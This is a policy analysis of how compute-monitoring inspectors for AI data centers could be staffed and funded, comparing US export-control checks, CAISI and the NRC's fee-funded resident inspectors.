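# Who Should Employ and Fund Compute-Monitoring Inspectors

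## What compute inspectors would do and the choices in staffing them

Compute means the chips that companies use to train and run AI systems, and the processing those chips do. A compute inspector checks whether a data center's chips and their use match what the operator declared or what a rule permits, either on site or from the data center's records and sensors. The idea is borrowed from arms control and export control. Governments that want to cap the size of AI training runs, or keep certain chips out of certain countries, need someone to check whether the limits are being followed. An inspectorate is the organization that employs or directs the inspectors and receives their reports. A declared site is a data center whose operator has reported it to the inspectorate.

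No dedicated compute inspectorate appears to exist as of early October 2026. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found in April that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that companies report themselves, and that none of them has an independent technical way to check those figures. In September, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) was still proposing on-site inspection of data centers. Some demand for an inspectorate comes from the industry itself. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI labs want a neutral, government-backed way to verify that a slowdown is happening, because no company can credibly slow down alone.

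### Why anyone can inspect compute at all

Ansari gives three reasons for regulating AI through compute. Training runs need physical infrastructure that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can deny people access to advanced chips. And chip operations can be counted, which gives a rough proxy for what a model can do. Data and algorithms lack these properties, since anyone can copy a file without leaving a trace. The high cost of training also helps regulators. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a cyber weapon might need a few hundred dollars of ordinary hardware, while an AI system of even middling significance costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

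The supply of chips is also finite, so each chip that inspectors account for leaves fewer for hidden work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the company that owns them. They can probably trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That is a loose limit on hidden work, since a million chips would fill ten sites equivalent to 100,000 H100s each (the H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip that analysts use as a unit). The paper describes a hidden site of that size as difficult to conceal.

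The main complication is distributed training, in which several separate data centers act as one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect it to improve enough that clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could matter. They would therefore track chips rather than buildings, starting at the factories. Fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips.

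### Counting chips against a declaration

The simplest job is an inventory. The operator declares how many chips it has at a site, with serial numbers. The inspector walks the floor, reads serial numbers off the hardware and compares them with the declaration and the operator's records. An auditor's habits and some familiarity with servers would be enough for most of this work. The inspector needs access to the data hall and also to purchase and export records, because without a list of what should be there, the inspector can't tell whether any chips are missing.

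Harack and colleagues say that frequent full inspections of millions of chips are infeasible. They would reserve human inspectors for an initial check of all the hardware in a data center, re-checks of small portions after maintenance or a challenge, and random inspections.

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a fairly small random sample. If an operator has removed a fraction *f* of the declared chips and the inspector picks *n* serial numbers at random, the chance of hitting at least one missing chip is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 1% of the chips gone, 300 picks give a 95% chance of detection. With 0.1% gone, the same chance takes about 3,000 picks. The size of the site barely affects these numbers. But the calculation holds only if the inspector chooses the serial numbers and the label on each case belongs to the chip inside. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*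 warns that people can forge an on-site inspection, citing the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China.

Chips could eventually report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers at known places, and the response time would put an upper limit on its distance from each server. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could make a different chip answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure against a state that tries to extract the key, and that more secure ones would take at least two years to develop.

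### Checking seals and cameras

A chip count is accurate only for the day of the visit. To cover the time between visits, Scher and Thiergart suggest putting tamper-evident seals on the chips and pointing cameras at them, most likely cameras the inspectors install themselves. Inspectors must then return to check that the seals are intact, that the cameras still cover the chips, and that nobody has swapped the monitoring equipment for a lookalike. They need training in electronics and in detecting tampering, and the right to leave equipment in someone else's building. Software can review the footage and raise alarms remotely, but it can't confirm that the camera itself is trustworthy.

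How much human presence this needs is an open question. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes occasional, random inspections of seals and sensors, but constant surveillance of the monitoring devices' cabling. He doubts that anti-tamper technology alone will hold against a highly capable adversary any time soon, so he assumes cameras, sensors or vetted guards on site. Repairs add to the need for inspectors because AI chips fail often, and each replacement is a chance to slip something in unless an inspector oversees the work. Harack and colleagues leave the cost of having someone present for every repair to further research. If every repair does need an inspector, the job belongs to a resident inspector, a government inspector stationed permanently at one site.

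The strictest version is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would require continuous on-site verification of declared clusters, by methods including in-person inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. If the treaty's technical body judged the available methods insufficient, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved mechanisms would continually verify that they stayed off.

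### Portal monitoring

Portal monitoring means continuously checking what enters and leaves a site through its gates, as American inspectors once did outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. Scher and Thiergart think data centers' existing fences and cameras would probably be enough, provided both sides can monitor them jointly. They rate the arrangement as feasible in under two years.

This is the least technical of the tasks. The inspector has to recognize a server, read a shipping manifest and stay alert overnight. But staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time people before anyone takes leave. Cameras and scanners could cut that number a good deal. The inspector needs access only to the perimeter and to incoming and outgoing freight, which operators may find easier to accept than visitors in the data hall. However, checks at the gate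 only control physical objects. A model can leave by fiber-optic cable, and what an outsider can measure from the perimeter (power draw, heat, network traffic) gives only clues about what the chips are doing.

### Sampling workload records

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. One method is "compute accounting", in which the operator logs every job and the inspector confirms a random sample of the entries. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a hidden training run could use no more of them than remain unverified. To confirm an entry, the inspector re-runs part of the job on a separate cluster that both sides trust and checks that the results match. The inspector needs the code to do this, and often the model itself, which may be the most sensitive thing at the site.

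Machine-learning engineers and cryptographers would design and run such checks, but software has to do most of the daily work. In Cankaya's design, network taps (devices that copy the traffic between machines) produce short digital fingerprints of everything that passes, and the inspectorate receives only these fingerprints. It can later challenge the operator to feed a random portion of the underlying data into a sealed evaluation system, which discloses only a pre-agreed type of answer. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. The hardware is at the pilot stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering firm's trial on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

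One cheaper option is software that looks only at signals such as power use and network traffic. It has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Scher and Thiergart prefer another cheaper option, limiting bandwidth. The operator would divide its chips into pods of, say, 128, with outside connections fast enough to serve text to users but too slow for the pods to train a large model together. Inspectors could confirm this from the networking equipment, with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. A technician can check cabling, so inspection would become a fairly ordinary job instead of a very specialized one, but the bandwidth limit would rule out some legitimate uses such as video.

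### Visiting suspected undeclared sites

All of these checks happen at declared sites, and a determined cheat would do the prohibited work elsewhere. Leads on hidden sites would come from intelligence agencies, power-grid data, satellite images and employees who report them. Satellites can spot construction, but they are unlikely to distinguish an AI data center from any other kind, so someone eventually has to visit the site. Arms-control negotiators call this a challenge inspection. It requires an investigator more than an engineer, and a legal right to enter on short notice, which no sensor can replace. Harack and colleagues warn that states can abuse that right by demanding entry to places that interest them for other reasons.

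A visit that finds nothing also proves little about other sites. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verification regime can rely mainly on searching for secret sites, except perhaps those with more than 50,000 chips. This makes counting declared chips more important, because the count limits how many chips could be missing.

### Five choices that people run together

Deciding who inspectors should work for involves at least five questions: who employs them, who pays, who assigns them to sites, who receives their reports, and who can dismiss them.

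Inspectors can work for three main types of employer. A national agency employs them as civil servants under domestic law. An international body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, employs them on behalf of its member states. A private contractor supplies them to whoever hires it. A contractor that checks compliance and is neither the regulator nor the inspected firm is called a third-party auditor.

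Funding for inspectors can come from several sources. An appropriation is money that a legislature grants an agency, usually for one year. An inspection fee is what a firm pays the public body that inspects it. A pooled levy falls on the whole industry and goes into a common fund, so that no firm pays its own inspector. An assessed contribution is the share of an international body's budget that a member state must pay. The inspected firm can also hire and pay an auditor itself.

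Suppose two countries both make their compute inspectors employees of a national agency, and then decide the other four questions differently:

| Choice | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | A pooled levy on all operators | The inspected operator, by the hour |
| Who assigns | The agency, by lottery, with yearly rotation | The operator, from the agency's list |
| Who receives the report | The agency and a legislative committee, at the same time | The operator first, for comment, then the agency |
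| Who can dismiss | An independent board, for stated cause | The agency's director, at will |

An inspector in Country B who finds too many missing chips can expect fewer assignments, an argument over the draft report and perhaps a phone call from the operator to the director. Capture, the drift of an inspector or agency toward serving the firms it oversees, can happen without bribes. It requires only that inspectors be penalized for strictness but not for leniency. The inspector in Country A has the same employer but much less reason to fear being penalized.

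### What the technical proposals settle about staffing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own: security features built into chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three depend on people and need the least preparation. But whistleblowers and interviewees work for the inspected side, so relying on them settles little about how to hire inspectors.

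Two of the longest surveys deliberately set aside the institutional question. Scher and Thiergart write that institutional details are not their focus. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution is desirable, but they distinguish direct verification, in which a state or international body inspects for itself, from indirect verification, in which it relies on an intermediary such as a domestic regulator. They expect the inspecting side to prefer direct verification because it provides better information, and the inspected side to prefer indirect verification because it better protects secrecy.

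*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* comes closer to specifying an employer. The inspector would come from either the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls, or an accredited auditor with secure access to export data. These are very different employers, and accreditation alone doesn't determine who chooses or pays the auditor. Cankaya writes that the inspected side may insist on teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch each other, in case a rival has compromised one of them. Otherwise, he would like to eliminate manual inspection wherever possible.

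Ansari rates the mechanisms that a treaty would most need as the least mature, and cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. Until then, an inspectorate needs people who know data centers, and it would have to compete with operators to hire them. Hindustan Times' *What it's like to work in one of America's data centers* counts roughly 2,700 operating facilities in the United States and nearly 400 under construction. Skills in electrical systems, networking and cooling are in high demand, and hourly maintenance and installation workers earn about 42% more than in similar jobs elsewhere. Operators could also hire away experienced inspectors.

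## Government inspectors paid from annual appropriations: US export controls and CAISI

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggested two possible employers for chip inspectors, one of which was the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS officers already do similar work, visiting foreign buyers to check whether controlled American goods are where they should be. Congress funds the officers through an annual appropriation, and the companies they visit pay nothing.

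BIS is only a partial model for a compute inspectorate. Export controls apply to goods that leave the country, so the bureau does not routinely check chips inside American data centers. It also has to cover every other kind of sensitive export, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

### How an end-use check works

BIS calls these visits end-use checks. The aim is to find out whether a foreign buyer is a real business and whether it uses American goods as it promised. Some checks happen before BIS grants an export license and others after the goods have shipped. A check on a shipment of chips would go roughly like this:

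1. Analysts in Washington pick a buyer, using license applications, shipping data or a tip.
2. They send the paperwork to an export control officer, a BIS official posted in the region.
3. The officer arranges a visit with the company and, in many countries, with the host government.
4. At the site, the officer asks to see the chips, compares quantities and serial numbers with the paperwork, and asks what the buyer uses them for and whether it has passed any on.
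5. The officer reports to Washington, where BIS decides whether to approve the license, open an investigation or restrict the buyer.

The buyer can refuse to let the officer in, because BIS officers have no police powers abroad. They need the company's agreement and at least the tolerance of the host government. In China, under a 2004 understanding, the commerce ministry also arranges the visits and sends an official along. This gives the buyer warning, and the ministry can block a check by never agreeing to a date.

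BIS responded in October 2022 with a policy of restricting trade with companies it can't check. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List, which can cut off most purchases. The threat works on a data center operator that wants more Nvidia chips, but much less well on one that already has all the chips it expects to get, and not at all on one that buys from Huawei.

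Few people do these checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists 12 officers overseas, in Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt, Helsinki and Ottawa. The bureau's criminal investigators, called special agents, do checks in regions that no officer covers. In fiscal 2024 the bureau completed over 1,440 checks in 60 countries. If the 12 officers had done all of them, each would have averaged 120, or about one every two working days. The true average is lower because agents did some. Still, that pace is better suited to confirming that a company exists than to finding 300 randomly chosen serial numbers in a large data center.

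The investigators also have heavy caseloads. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave their average caseload as 26 in one part of its budget document and 23 in another, compared with 6 to 10 for FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar work. A year later, the head of the bureau still described its enforcement resources as "spread too thin" in testimony to Congress (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

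### What BIS asked for and what Congress granted

BIS asked for $303 million and 830 posts for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, up from the $191 million and 585 posts it had in fiscal 2024. Nearly all of the extra $112 million was for enforcement, including 193 more special agents and 18 more officers abroad.

The House Appropriations Committee proposed the full amount (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025). Three days later, the Senate committee approved only $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). Congress settled on $235 million (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY26 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*), so the bureau got about 39% of the increase it requested.

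BIS made a larger request for fiscal 2027. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* gives the total as $450 million and 1,077 positions, which is 91.5% more money than Congress had just granted. Kessler explained that most of it would go to the enforcement unit, which would grow from $122 million and 299 posts to $301 million and 669 posts. The number of enforcement officials abroad would rise from 25 to 65. Some of the request is unrelated to inspection, such as about $20 million for investigations into whether imports threaten national security, which the president uses to justify tariffs.

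As of early December 2026, Congress has not settled the fiscal 2027 figure. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* describes a draft bill that would provide $414.2 million. The government is running until December 11 on a continuing resolution, which keeps spending largely at the previous year's levels, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office is already preparing for another one that would last until March 31, halfway through the fiscal year.

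### Do the agents pay for themselves?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has told appropriators that new enforcement agents would cover their own cost through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) quotes him as saying that agents bring in "between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines annually".

The bureau's figures support this only as a long-run average. Since 2012, penalties have averaged over $3.3 million a year per special agent, but much of that money came from a handful of cases, including $1.19 billion from the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and $300 million from the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023. In fiscal 2024, BIS reported about $11.5 million in civil penalties and criminal fines, while its enforcement unit had a budget of $86 million. Penalties rose to $324 million in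 2025, according to Kessler, who also cites a single settlement of $252 million with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment.

This argument would work poorly for compute inspection. Inspectors would mostly confirm that operators had told the truth, and in a good year they might collect no fines. An inspectorate that had promised revenue to the committee that funds it would also have a reason to pursue large companies that can pay and to neglect shell companies and hidden sites.

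### The Chip Security Act

A bill now close to passing could add a lot of inspection work. The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) would require a way to detect whether anyone has diverted an exported AI chip to a forbidden destination. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

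The amount of work the act would create depends on which security mechanism the Commerce Department chooses. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), would give Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. Commerce could choose "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved location, or something else, such as chips that report their own position. With self-reporting chips, BIS would mainly need engineers to read the signals and a few officers to visit when a chip went missing. Audits would require people to inspect every foreign data center that holds covered chips in person, which 25 officials abroad could not do.

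Those people might not be government employees. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) says BIS would place the requirement on exporters, and it estimates public spending of no more than $12 million over the period its estimate covers. That would not pay for a large force of government inspectors. Presumably exporters and their customers would do or pay for most of the checking, and BIS would read the reports. In that case, a chip seller would hire the auditor who counts its own customers' chips.

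Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An operator who knows the date can borrow chips to cover for missing ones. This objection seems right, and letting an operator choose which serial numbers to show creates the same problem. Commerce could fix it by requiring short-notice visits in its regulations, at least where the host government would permit them.

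The final wording could also change the timetable. Huizenga's June 2026 version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have Commerce first assess which mechanisms are possible. Eastland's sources say the changes to the three chip bills in the defense package are minimal, but Congress had not released the final text when they spoke.

Opponents expect such requirements to drive customers away. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) is by a former congressman who voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under arms-export rules and now thinks the vote helped foreign manufacturers sell satellites without American parts. He also cites the semiconductor industry's warning that the new chip mechanisms are "untested". His main evidence from the chip market is Huawei's growing sales in China, which he blames on earlier limits on what American companies could sell there. That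 evidence gives some reason to worry about export bans, but little indication of how buyers would react to an occasional audit.

To enforce another new rule, inspectors would need to look at how chips are used. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes a Commerce rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license for some shipments to foreign data centers that provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. An operator may also need a license to start serving such a customer with chips it already has. Inspectors can't detect a violation of this second requirement by counting chips, because every chip could be where the operator declared it. They would need the customer contracts and probably some workload records.

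### CAISI and the difficulty of hiring experts

Checking workloads takes people who understand how AI companies train and run models, and BIS has few of them. BIS listed 33 technical staff in its 2026 budget request. They advise roughly 150 criminal investigators on which goods need licenses, and the subjects these staff cover include chemistry and biology. Most of the Commerce Department's AI specialists work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models.

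CAISI is tiny, with a budget of $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. H.R. 9363, a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would give the center a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the center needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure as an amendment but withdrew it because, he said, nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. Even if the bill passes, it would normally only authorize the money, and appropriators would still have to grant it every year.

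More money wouldn't turn CAISI into an inspectorate either. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (Young and Cantwell, 2026), a Senate bill to establish the center in law, would have it assess AI systems using public information or whatever companies volunteer, and would give its director no new enforcement powers. CAISI could still develop methods for an agency with a right of entry to use, since the bill lists the physical infrastructure used to train AI, including cloud infrastructure, among the subjects for voluntary testing standards. AI developers could take part by joining a consortium that the director would have to consult at least every quarter.

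Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. Ordinary federal salaries top out a little below $200,000 a year, and a senior researcher at a leading AI company can make several times that. Kratsios's remedy is to recruit experts for "tours of duty", short periods in government between jobs elsewhere. A researcher might well accept a lower salary for two years, though not for a whole career, to do interesting work or serve the public.

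Tours of duty are a problem for an inspectorate because inspectors may return to the industry they inspected. Suppose an engineer leaves an AI company, spends two years inspecting data centers and hopes to go back. She may hesitate to accuse a future employer of hiding a training run, particularly if the evidence is ambiguous. She also learns how her old employer's competitors work, which makes them less willing to let her in.

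US ethics law covers part of this. Federal employees can't work on matters affecting a company they are negotiating with for a job, and after they leave they can't represent a company to the government in specific matters they handled. But they can take the job, and the law can't do much about someone who is only hoping for an offer. A long ban on joining inspected firms would address that, but it would also deter many of the people that tours of duty are supposed to attract. The Young and Cantwell bill has separate sections on hiring technical experts and on auditing temporary fellows, so Congress is at least considering both recruitment and security.

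The United Kingdom has relied more on higher pay. In 2023 its government put £100 million into the body that became the AI Security Institute. This was start-up funding rather than an annual budget, but it was many times what CAISI gets in a year. The institute has advertised senior technical jobs at up to about £145,000, roughly half of it a special allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary. That is well short of what a leading AI company pays, but such an allowance lets an agency roughly double the pay of a few dozen specialists without raising everyone else's.

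A compute inspectorate would need machine-learning engineers only for the workload checks. People who read serial numbers, examine seals or watch a gate are hired from the same job market as data-center technicians, where the gap between government and private pay is much smaller. It would make sense to have people on short tours design the workload checks, and to leave visits and findings to permanent staff who don't expect to work for the companies they inspect.

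### Yearly budgets

BIS's funding has grown under annual appropriations, although the usual complaint is that legislators starve agencies funded this way. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Congress then added another 23% in fiscal 2026, when the president wanted to cut many other agencies. Support from both parties for controls on technology for China helps. CAISI's budget, meanwhile, stayed flat for three years.

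Uncertainty about funding has been the bigger problem for BIS. The president signed its fiscal 2026 appropriation on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Agencies generally can't start new programs under stopgap funding, and recruiting an officer for a posting in Singapore is hard without knowing whether there will be money for the job. GAO recommended that the Commerce Department do long-term workforce planning, but the bureau has to do it without knowing next year's budget.

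Even when Congress appropriates money, an agency may not receive it. In 2025 the White House budget director froze billions of dollars that Congress had labeled as emergency funding, and Export Compliance Manager (2025) reports that a Senate committee wrote to him about the BIS budget. That year, $20 million of the bureau's $191 million was labeled as emergency funding.

Congress has partly fixed this problem for BIS by letting it keep $76 million of the $191 million until spent, instead of losing whatever was left at the end of the year. A compute inspectorate could ask for the same treatment for most of its budget, which would let it keep its inspectors working when an appropriation is late. Agencies funded by fees from the firms they inspect avoid much of this problem, but they depend on those firms for money.

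### Direction by the government of the day

The main advantages of this model are that the firms BIS inspects can't cut its budget or choose its officers, and that BIS can fine them or deny them licenses. But BIS officers answer to an administration that also wants other things from those firms and from foreign governments.

American chip policy has changed quickly. The Trump administration scrapped the previous administration's rule on chip exports to third countries, and by mid-2025 export controls had become part of trade negotiations with China, as Axios reported. In January 2026 the administration moved licenses for Nvidia's H200 chip from presumed denial to case-by-case review, according to The Lobby News. It also paused a rule that would have extended restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies. Elected governments are entitled to change their policies, but an officer who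 finds diverted chips during trade negotiations may find that no senior official wants to pursue the case, and the companies being inspected know this. Some members of Congress want a say in licensing, and the AI OVERWATCH Act, another bill in the defense package, would in its original form give Congress 30 days to block certain licenses.

The Commerce Department also helps American companies sell abroad. Its International Trade Administration (ITA) does most of this work and received $582 million in fiscal 2026, about two and a half times what BIS got. The US government is also promoting packages of American chips, models and infrastructure to allies. The Senate's draft for 2027 would narrow the gap between the two budgets, with $590 million for ITA and $414.2 million for BIS. But the same cabinet secretary would still be responsible for both promoting exports and carrying out inspections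 that could embarrass the buyers.

The same person has sometimes held both roles. Commercial officers at American embassies, whose main job is to help US companies find customers, have carried out some of the end-use checks in places without a BIS officer. They may have to inspect a data center whose operator a colleague has just spent months persuading to buy American products. Posting more BIS officers abroad would reduce the need for this. Moving inspectors out of the Commerce Department altogether would also mean that they no longer share a boss with export promoters, but a new agency would have to build its own network of overseas posts and secure its own annual appropriation.

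## Government inspectors paid by fees: nuclear plants and banks

Taxpayers don't have to pay for government inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, gets nearly all of its money from banks. Inspectors might go easy on the companies that pay for them. The risk seems to depend mostly on whether a company can take its fee to a different regulator, which banks can often do but nuclear plants can't.

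### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

NRC inspectors work full time at every operating nuclear plant in the country. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, tested this from 1974 to 1976, and the NRC placed 20 inspectors at plants in 1978. The Three Mile Island accident a year later sped up the program, and by 1981 it covered every operating plant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

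The inspectors have an office on site. The NRC says that on any given day they might visit the control room, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, or ask plant workers about safety concerns. They also take complaints from employees and give the agency its first assessment when something goes wrong. A resident inspector at a data center could do similar work, such as reading job logs and watching chip replacements.

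The NRC generally assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors, and three to a site with three. In 2022 it had about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel plants and construction sites. The NRC doesn't ask them to watch a plant around the clock. Its guidance calls for at least 50 hours a year at each site of "deep backshift" inspection (late at night, on weekends and on holidays). Those periods add up to more than 4,000 hours a year, so an inspector who does the minimum is there for about 1% of them. That would be plenty for surprise checks of seals and serial numbers at a data center, but not for overseeing every repair, since chips also fail at night.

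The agency has several rules to stop inspectors from getting too close to the people they work beside. An inspector can stay at one plant for at most seven years. The limit used to be five, and NRC staff (1997) thought it had helped keep inspectors objective, but they planned a trial of seven years because they also wanted inspectors who knew the plant. Inspectors usually live nearby, but the agency discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to tell their managers about any existing relationships at the plant.

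Federal rules also bar many NRC employees, along with their spouses and minor children, from owning shares in companies on a list that includes reactor owners. Former inspectors can work for a plant owner, subject to the same ethics law that applies to all federal employees.

These rules would need some adjusting for compute inspectors. A few companies own many of the largest data centers, so moving an inspector from one Microsoft site to another wouldn't make her much more independent of Microsoft. The ban on shares would also be awkward, because engineers from a leading AI company may own stock in it worth far more than a government salary, and they may not be able to sell it quickly. An inspectorate could keep them away from their old employer's sites, but they would still profit from causing trouble for its competitors.

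### How the NRC charges for inspection

Congress appropriates the NRC's budget every year, as it does for BIS. The difference is that the NRC must then recover about 100% of that budget from license holders and applicants, apart from some activities that the law excludes, such as certain work on homeland security and advanced reactors. It charges by the hour for work that concerns a particular company, including inspections. It then divides the remaining cost among license holders as annual fees. The amounts for the last two years come from the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026):

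| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total budget | $944.1 million | $971.5 million |
| Excluded from fee recovery | $137.1 million | $152.6 million |
| Service fees, mostly hourly | $205.4 million | $188.2 million |
| Annual fees | $603.4 million | $630.6 million |
| Hourly rate | $318 | $337 |
| Annual fee per operating reactor | $5.319 million | $5.554 million |
| Staff in direct regulatory work | 1,703 | 1,582 |

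In fiscal 2026, then, fees cover $818.8 million, or 84% of the total budget.

The hourly rate covers much more than an inspector's salary. The NRC divides $788.9 million of salaries, support and overhead by the hours its staff spend on direct regulatory work, which it estimates at 1,481 per person per year. The result is $337 an hour, or about $500,000 per person per year. Salaries and benefits for those staff make up less than half of that.

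Under this system, neither an inspector nor her agency has much financial reason to please a plant. A plant saves $33,700 for every 100 hours of inspection it avoids, but the NRC doesn't lose that money. Congress has already set the budget, so when the agency bills fewer hours, it raises the annual fees to make up the difference. In 2026, for example, the NRC expected to bill operating reactors $15.5 million less in service fees and gave that as one of the main reasons for a higher annual fee.

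The NRC also need not lose revenue when a plant closes, because it divides its total annual charge among the operating reactors. In 2025 the Palisades plant in Michigan returned to operating status, raising the number of reactors sharing the charge from 94 to 95. If Palisades had stayed shut and the total had been the same, every other reactor would have owed about $59,000 more.

But the agency still can't spend anything unless Congress appropriates the money. During the lapse in appropriations in fall 2025, the NRC's *Resident Inspector* page carried a notice that the agency had ceased normal operations, except for critical health and safety functions and some other priority work. This happened even though reactor owners must pay most of the agency's costs. To keep working through a lapse, a compute inspectorate funded the same way would need a legal exemption for its inspectors or carry-over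 money like BIS's.

### What changed at the NRC in 2025 and 2026

Fee income also did little to protect the agency from the White House. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, through Executive Order 14300, to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale. The next month he dismissed one of its five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had acted without cause.

The NRC then lost staff, and its fiscal 2026 budget assumes about 121 fewer people in direct regulatory work, a drop of 7%. About 96 of the lost posts were in reactor safety. Most of the drop came from voluntary departures, many through the government's deferred resignation program, which kept paying federal employees for several months if they agreed to leave. Since companies cover most of the NRC's payroll, taxpayers probably saved very little. The companies didn't get a lower bill either. The total budget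 rose by $27.4 million, mainly for licensing advanced reactors and an office relocation. The hourly rate rose by 5.9%, largely because the agency had to spread its overhead over fewer people.

Inspection has also shrunk somewhat. The NRC reduced its spending on overseeing operating reactors and attributes the cut to "streamlining inspection workload", including supplier inspections and evaluations of events at plants.

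Two other changes affect companies that want to build new reactors. Since October 2025, applicants for advanced reactors have paid a reduced hourly rate, now $154, which excludes the agency's overhead. From August 2026, a fixed cap limits what the NRC can charge for certain reviews that companies request, chiefly of license applications. The cap is meant to make costs predictable and push staff to work faster. It doesn't apply to routine inspections, and it would be a bad idea for compute inspectors, because an inspector who noticed something odd late in a visit would have no hours left to investigate it.

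### Davis-Besse

The best-known failure of the resident inspector program happened at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that boric acid had leaked through cracks in the lid of the reactor vessel and eaten a football-sized hole more than six inches deep into the steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. The hole had been growing for years, and NRC inspectors had worked at the plant the whole time.

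They had even seen signs of it. GAO reported in 2004 that the resident inspectors knew about acid deposits on the lid and about air monitors that kept clogging with them. But they didn't know that these signs could indicate a serious problem, so they didn't fully report them to colleagues who might have recognized the problem.

The NRC also missed a chance to stop the reactor earlier. In the fall of 2001, its staff worried about cracks of this kind and drafted an order that would have shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refueling stop planned for spring, and the two sides settled on mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had agreed to wait in large part to save the company money.

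It's hard to blame the fees for any of this. The annual fee for Davis-Besse was due whether or not the plant ran in January, and the NRC's budget didn't depend on the outcome. The inspectors lacked specialist knowledge, and their superiors worried about the finances of a company they regulated. Both problems could also occur at an agency funded entirely by taxes.

A resident inspector at a data center could easily make the same mistake. She might notice that one group of chips runs at full power day and night, although the logs show it answering only occasional questions from users, and not see why that matters. She needs to know which oddities to report, even if she isn't a machine-learning engineer, and someone with the right expertise has to read her reports. The NRC has such specialists in its regional offices and headquarters, but in this case they never got all the relevant information.

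### How banks choose their regulator

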